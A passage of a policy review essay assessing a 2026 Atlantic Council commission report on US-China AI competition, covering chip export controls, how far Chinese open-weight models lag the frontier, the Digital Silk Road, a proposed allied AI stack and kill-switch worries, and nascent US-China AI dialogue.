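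Zhong Xinlong, a Chinese analyst interviewed in that article, argues that moving inference to Huawei chips would free the more advanced chips for developing the next generation of models. If he is right, Huawei can weaken the export controls even if its chips never match NVIDIA's. DeepSeek's release is much weaker evidence that China can train leading models without foreign chips.

### How far behind the models are

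Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For each model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of AI progress. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

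Amazon can buy all the advanced chips it can afford, so export controls cannot explain Ergo's longer lag. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, and Raschka's comparison between open-weight models partly reflects that choice. His figure for Kimi is a better guide to the gap between the two countries, though it may be too low, because American companies may have reached the same score earlier with models they had not released.

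The lag also shows no clear trend. It was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 at its release, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose lag then grew to 93 days only because a month passed. The gap can look even smaller on the day a model launches. When Kimi K3.1 Pro became available in October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only one American model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored higher on a related index.

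These results support the second half of Brackett's verdict, that the controls have not handicapped China. But Chinese companies trained the models while they could still rent foreign chips, so the models are little evidence of what happens when the controls work. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could grow to as much as nine months as Washington restricts chips and American companies act to stop others from copying their models' outputs. If the lag widens in 2027, it will be better evidence than anything the Commission had, although it will be hard to separate the effect of the chip restrictions from that of the action against copying.

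### Packaging, testing and older chips

Brackett's main advice is to treat export controls as one part of a wider industrial policy. She says Washington should calibrate them to constrain adversaries without alienating allies or undermining "the commercial viability of US companies". The principle is hard to disagree with, but she does not say which chips Washington should license or how much lost business would be too much.

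Brackett wants Congress to extend its incentives for chip factories to packaging, assembly and testing. A processor leaves the factory as a bare piece of silicon, which another plant must connect to memory, enclose and test before anyone can use it. Advanced packaging, which joins several such pieces closely enough to work as one, has become a bottleneck in the United States. Without those incentives, an American factory could make advanced silicon and still have to send it abroad for finishing.

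She also thinks policymakers have paid too much attention to the most advanced AI chips. Her example of a neglected type is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a customer can rearrange after buying it. Engineers use FPGAs when they need too few specialized chips to justify designing a new one, or when the design may have to change later. Weapons, telecommunications networks and some AI inference depend on FPGAs.

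Manufacturers make FPGAs on older production lines, where China has used state money to build enormous capacity. China also has an advantage in assembling, testing and packaging them, so Brackett recommends incentives for allied countries to build plants for this work. US export controls would not help much here, since the danger is that the United States and its allies come to depend on Chinese supply. This is one of the more original parts of the chapter, though Brackett does not say how large the subsidies would need to be to compete with Beijing's.

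### What chip sales would cost at home

The 2026 report gives two opposing warnings about chip sales. Brackett worries that strict controls could damage American companies, including chip makers, two of which had seats on the commission. In the energy chapter, Joseph Webster and Frank Willey worry that selling advanced chips to adversaries could raise prices for data centers at home. Cloud companies would then have less money for new data centers and the power plants that supply them, and would place fewer of the large orders that could make small nuclear reactors and geothermal energy cheaper.

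Webster and Willey cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI researchers that AI accelerators, the specialized chips that do most of the computing, made up roughly 44 percent of hardware and energy costs. If the price of these chips rose by 10 percent and nothing else changed, the total cost would rise by 4.4 percent, and a fixed budget would buy about 4 percent less. Energy accounts for only 2 to 6 percent of the cost of training, so a 10 percent rise in electricity prices would add at most 0.6 percent.

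The 10 percent is an assumption, and Webster and Willey do not estimate how much sales to China would raise prices, which depends on supply. During a shortage, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American companies, and a ban costs the manufacturer little because other customers are waiting. When factories have spare capacity, exports hardly affect prices at home, and a ban reduces the manufacturer's income. Both warnings can therefore be right, but not at the same time. Webster and Willey could have made the report more useful by explaining how policymakers can recognize which situation they are in.

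In late 2026 it looked more like a shortage. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut NVIDIA's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, but Colette Kress, NVIDIA's acting chief executive, said the backlog of orders for newer chips would protect the company's overall revenue. Licensed H200 sales, at $2.4 billion in a quarter, were small by comparison. If Chinese demand was raising prices for American buyers, most of the pressure probably came from the foreign data centers that rented chips to Chinese companies.

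### Tighter or looser controls

People who want tighter controls can argue that the policy has never been properly tested. Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips, and Chinese developers made up much of the difference with smuggled or rented American hardware. The rented capacity alone was 1 million H100-equivalents, about 12 times Horinger's. Cutting off this supply could hurt Chinese developers well before Huawei can replace what they lose, and during a shortage it would leave more chips for American companies.

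Those who want looser controls reply that every restriction gives Huawei customers it could not have won in open competition, along with the experience of serving them. Jensen Huang, who ran NVIDIA until November 2026, said that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". DeepSeek's work on Ascend chips lends this some support, since software that other companies can reuse makes it easier for them to leave NVIDIA too. But the H200 episode is strong evidence against the idea that sales would keep China dependent, because Washington offered a good chip and Beijing turned away most of the deliveries to protect its own industry.

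This evidence favors tighter controls, at least for chipmaking machines and rented computing power. The case for them is weakest on the treatment of third countries. The November rule puts new conditions on buyers in five countries that are not in conflict with the United States, and data centers there may turn to other chip suppliers to keep their Chinese customers. Five months earlier, Brackett had warned against alienating allies, and the United States still needs foreign governments to help enforce the rules.

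## Authoritarian uses of AI and the proposed alliance of democracies

Export controls limit what Chinese companies can build, but other governments still choose whose AI to use. The 2026 Commission worries that many will choose China's and adopt Chinese methods of governing along with it. It proposes that the United States and its allies build and sell AI systems together.

### Surveillance at home and influence abroad

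In the introduction to the Atlantic Council's 2026 report, Graham Brookie and Coley Felt write that authoritarian states, including China and Russia, aim to use AI to "maintain absolute control at home" and to spread their influence abroad. They give no source or example for the claim about control at home, and they don't explain how Chinese police use AI or how much difference it makes to them. The claim is still true of China. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police used in Xinjiang and found that the system behind it flagged people for investigation for reasons such as using too much electricity.

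The Commission has better support for its claims about influence abroad, which draw on a study from the DFRLab, the center's sister program. *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (Thibaut, 2026) explains how China's program of building and financing digital infrastructure in other countries ties customers to Chinese suppliers. A Chinese state bank lends a government money for a mobile network, and Huawei or ZTE builds it. Chinese companies then add data centers, cloud services and applications such as traffic management or police cameras. Each part works best with other Chinese parts, so each addition makes it harder to change suppliers.

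The research group AidData estimated that China had put more than $74 billion into the program by 2021, and by then Huawei had built about 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks. Chinese cloud services in Southeast Asia commonly cost 20 to 40 percent less than American ones. Huawei also claims to have supplied "Safe City" systems, which can include facial recognition and policing software, to more than 700 cities in over 100 countries.

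That last figure comes from Huawei itself, whose list of customer countries includes Spain and Brazil as well as much less free ones. Sales also don't show how the police use the cameras. Thibaut reports worries that buyers lack proper oversight but does not measure abuse. Some of her other figures look wrong. She writes that Chinese companies own nearly all the data centers in Mexico and the whole cloud market in Malaysia, yet Amazon and Microsoft run cloud data centers in both countries.

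Evidence that the program buys political support is mixed. Thibaut cites research finding that countries that received more of China's commercial-style finance voted more like China in the UN General Assembly, especially if they were democracies. But she cites a study of Latin America finding that governments that already disagreed with Washington at the UN borrowed more from China, so some of the agreement probably came before the loans.

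In July 2024 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries develop their AI capacity, which the United States did not oppose. In 2025 China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. In the closing chapter of the 2026 report, Brookie, Matt Petit and Ryan Pan present such diplomacy as part of a plan for an alternative global order. Thibaut agrees about Beijing's aims but thinks the countries that support it are mostly being pragmatic, since they need infrastructure and training.

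Her study describes the Digital Silk Road as less orderly than the Commission does. Tencent and Alibaba, for example, relabeled investments they had already planned in Southeast Asia as Digital Silk Road projects to gain political support. Customers also have complaints. Tanzania's Chinese-financed broadband network connected more people, but local firms got mostly low-value work and few Tanzanians learned to run the network. Some Chinese lenders require poor countries to keep export earnings in lender-controlled accounts, mostly in China, until they repay their loans. These problems give competitors an opening if they can offer an affordable alternative.

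### How far Chinese open models have spread

The Commission's claim that Chinese open models rose from 1.2 to 30 percent of global AI use during 2025 is wrong. The figures come from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter. Chinese open models came close to 30 percent "in some weeks" but averaged about 13 percent over the year. The 1.2 percent was also a weekly low, so the Commission compared one of the lowest weeks with the highest ones. Non-Chinese open models averaged 13.7 percent, and non-Chinese closed models averaged 70 percent.

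OpenRouter's traffic is also a poor sample of worldwide AI use. It misses people who use the ChatGPT app and companies that buy directly from OpenAI, which probably makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. But it also misses people who run open models on their own computers, which has the opposite effect. More than half of the open-model traffic was role-play and storytelling, which has little to do with the strategic dependence that worries the Commission. Aubakirova and colleagues work for OpenRouter and for one of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz, and they describe their results as indicative only.

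Other evidence does support the claim that Chinese open models have overtaken American ones. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that cumulative downloads of Chinese models had passed those of American models by August 2025. By March 2026 the gap was more than 400 million. Downloads are an imperfect measure, because one company's servers may fetch the same model thousands of times. According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Chinese models made up 60.5 percent of open-weight use in research papers that relied on a single family of models. Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for nearly half.

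Brackett compares foreign models with foreign telecommunications equipment, but downloaded models may give Beijing less power over their users. A telecommunications network needs its supplier for repairs and updates for years, whereas a company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it on its own machines even if Alibaba or the Chinese government objects, and its data need not go to China. The company still risks censored answers and hidden flaws, and it may come to rely on Chinese developers for the next version.

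Brackett's advice fits those risks well. She wants federal agencies to test Chinese open models and consider a model's origin before using it for sensitive work. She also wants US academic and nonprofit developers to get enough computing power to make better open models.

### The kill switch and the allied AI stack

The Trump administration's response is to export American AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave details of its American AI Export Program at a summit in India in February 2026. Leading AI companies from partner countries would connect their products to the American AI stack, and the World Bank and American lending agencies would help finance purchases. A new technology corps within the Peace Corps would help governments use AI in public services. Pax Silica, a State Department initiative, seeks supply partners for everything from refining minerals to making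 chips and models.

In the chapter on allies, Mark Scott and Pan argue that a wholly American stack is the wrong offer, at least for Europe. Many foreign customers use American AI through servers that an American company controls. Washington could order the company to cut off a country to win a diplomatic dispute, and European officials worry about this "kill switch". Scott and Pan consider the general fear of dependence reasonable. They give no example of Washington shutting off an ally's AI, but they mention the US government's recent territorial disputes as a reason allies are skeptical.

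They propose an allied AI stack instead, with parts from several countries. For example, a health ministry in Kenya might buy a system with American processors, South Korean memory chips and a French open model. The United States would also benefit, because allies are strong in several areas where it is weak, including chip fabrication, high-bandwidth memory and critical minerals.

The first step would be a joint export framework. The United States and its allies would align their export controls, encourage investment in a range of models and applications, and agree on security standards that exported products must meet. Scott and Pan want "provable technical controls" behind those standards so that buyers can check suppliers' promises. They give few details, but the controls might resemble existing methods. For instance, a customer can hold the only key to its encrypted data, and some chips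 can produce a signed record of the software they are running.

AI attachés at American embassies would then promote allied products as well as American ones. Governments would write common rules for classifying and sharing data, with privacy protections for countries that want to keep control of sensitive records. They would also pool what they learn about AI safety. The United States and Britain already test advanced models regularly, and Scott and Pan want both to share the results with other countries through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Eventually the members would exchange warnings about new risks in real time.

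Brookie, Petit and Pan add a system for sorting countries into core allies and partners, emerging partners, neutral countries and adversaries. An emerging partner would become a core ally by meeting clear standards, but they do not say what those standards should be. They warn against leaving out existing allies, a mistake the Biden administration made when its plan to license chips worldwide kept NATO members such as Poland and Portugal out of the top tier. Much of their chapter consists of open questions, including whether a country's contribution to the supply chain could replace some of its military commitments.

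### Would allies and middle powers want it?

The allied stack does not remove the kill switch, because most versions of it would still contain American chips or models that Washington could stop supplying. Aligned export controls might even make a cutoff more effective, because several governments would be ready to enforce it together. Scott and Pan address this risk directly by recommending that Washington plan for emergencies with its allies and give them "better assurances" that services will continue, though one president's assurance does not bind the next.

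Allies would be safer if they could keep a system running without American permission. To do that, they would need local operators, spare parts and copies of the models. Open-weight models provide the copies, so Brackett's plan for better American open models may reassure allies more than anything in the chapter on allies. Under that plan, the United States would also give up some control over how foreign customers use the technology.

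Digital sovereignty is a further difficulty, because governments that want their own AI industries will compete for the most valuable parts of the stack. Scott and Pan do not explain how the partners would divide the work. They report that, as of early 2026, governments favoring local companies over American ones was "more a risk than a reality", so Washington may still have time to reach agreements.

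Middle powers, countries with regional weight that are not superpowers, have less reason to choose a side. Brookie, Petit and Pan write that the United Arab Emirates has balanced its trade with the United States and China to gain advantages in AI. Chinese companies also adapt to customers in such countries. Thibaut reports that Alibaba licensed its technology to a cloud company in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi telecommunications operator owns 55 percent of that company and runs its operations. An American-led coalition would have to offer at least as much local control.

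The proposed coalition also has to decide how strictly to apply democratic standards to its members. Brookie, Petit and Pan suggest judging partners partly by whether their supply chains exclude technology from authoritarian states. Many African countries would fail that test because of their Huawei networks, and the Emirates, an authoritarian monarchy, would fit poorly in any alliance of democracies. Yet in the same chapter, Brookie, Petit and Pan call for a broad and flexible coalition that includes countries in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. A strict standard would keep out many of the countries that the Commission most wants to win over from China.

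The Commission acknowledges that trust in the United States has fallen. Scott and Pan advise Washington to talk less about American superiority and more about being a reliable partner. That is good advice, but allies will judge reliability mainly by what Washington does, and the Commission has no influence over that.

### Talking to Beijing

Neither the chapter on allies nor the closing chapter contains a proposal for talks with China. But the 1968 nuclear treaty that Scott and Pan take as their model included the Soviet Union, which joined because both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The countries that gave up nuclear weapons were promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Scott and Pan also want to stop terrorists from misusing AI, and China presumably shares that interest.

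The Trump administration did start talking to Beijing, three months after the Commission finished. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, even as Trump rejected guardrails in public. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the White House announced a channel for communicating about serious incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

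The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This promise will mean little until the two governments define human involvement and find a way to verify each other's compliance.

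These steps fall far short of the common rules hoped for in the center's first papers in 2021, but they address a problem that the allied stack cannot. If an AI system accidentally damaged a Chinese power grid, for example, a working line to Beijing might convince the Chinese government that it was not an attack, while warnings shared among American allies would do little. The talks do not conflict with building a coalition, and the Commission could have recommended both.

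### A softer line or a harder one

Thibaut argues that countries should not have to choose between two camps. She wants democracies to compete with China, but she says poorer countries adopt AI to create jobs and improve public services, and will see a campaign against China as outside pressure. She wants democracies to sell them systems made of interchangeable parts, so that they can change suppliers later, and to talk about development more than safety or democratic values. Brookie, Petit and Pan link to her study and also urge Washington to respond to its partners' needs. But in the same report, Scott and Pan want allies to unite around countering Chinese influence, the kind of message Thibaut warns against.

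People who favor a harder line think this approach is too slow. Agarwal warned that Chinese standards could leave countries dependent on Chinese suppliers, and this warning applies even more strongly to whole networks and data centers. If each purchase from a Chinese supplier makes the next one more likely, pressure works best before a government has bought much. Hard-liners can also argue that talks with Beijing weaken enforcement. Trump lent this some support when he suggested that his Commerce Secretary may have held back from acting against chip smuggling to avoid a quarrel with China.

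Washington has already pressed other countries to reject Chinese equipment, through the Clean Network initiative of Trump's first term. Thibaut finds that Beijing then mentioned the Digital Silk Road much less, but Chinese provinces took over much of the planning and issued 42 documents on it in 2021 alone. Security fears shut Chinese companies out of many rich countries, which could afford to buy from Ericsson or Nokia instead. That made poorer countries, which often could not afford those suppliers, more important to the Chinese companies. Between 2013 and 2021, China provided $679 billion for infrastructure abroad in five main sectors, compared with $76 billion from the United States. Scott and Pan do not say how much money the allied stack would need to compete with that.
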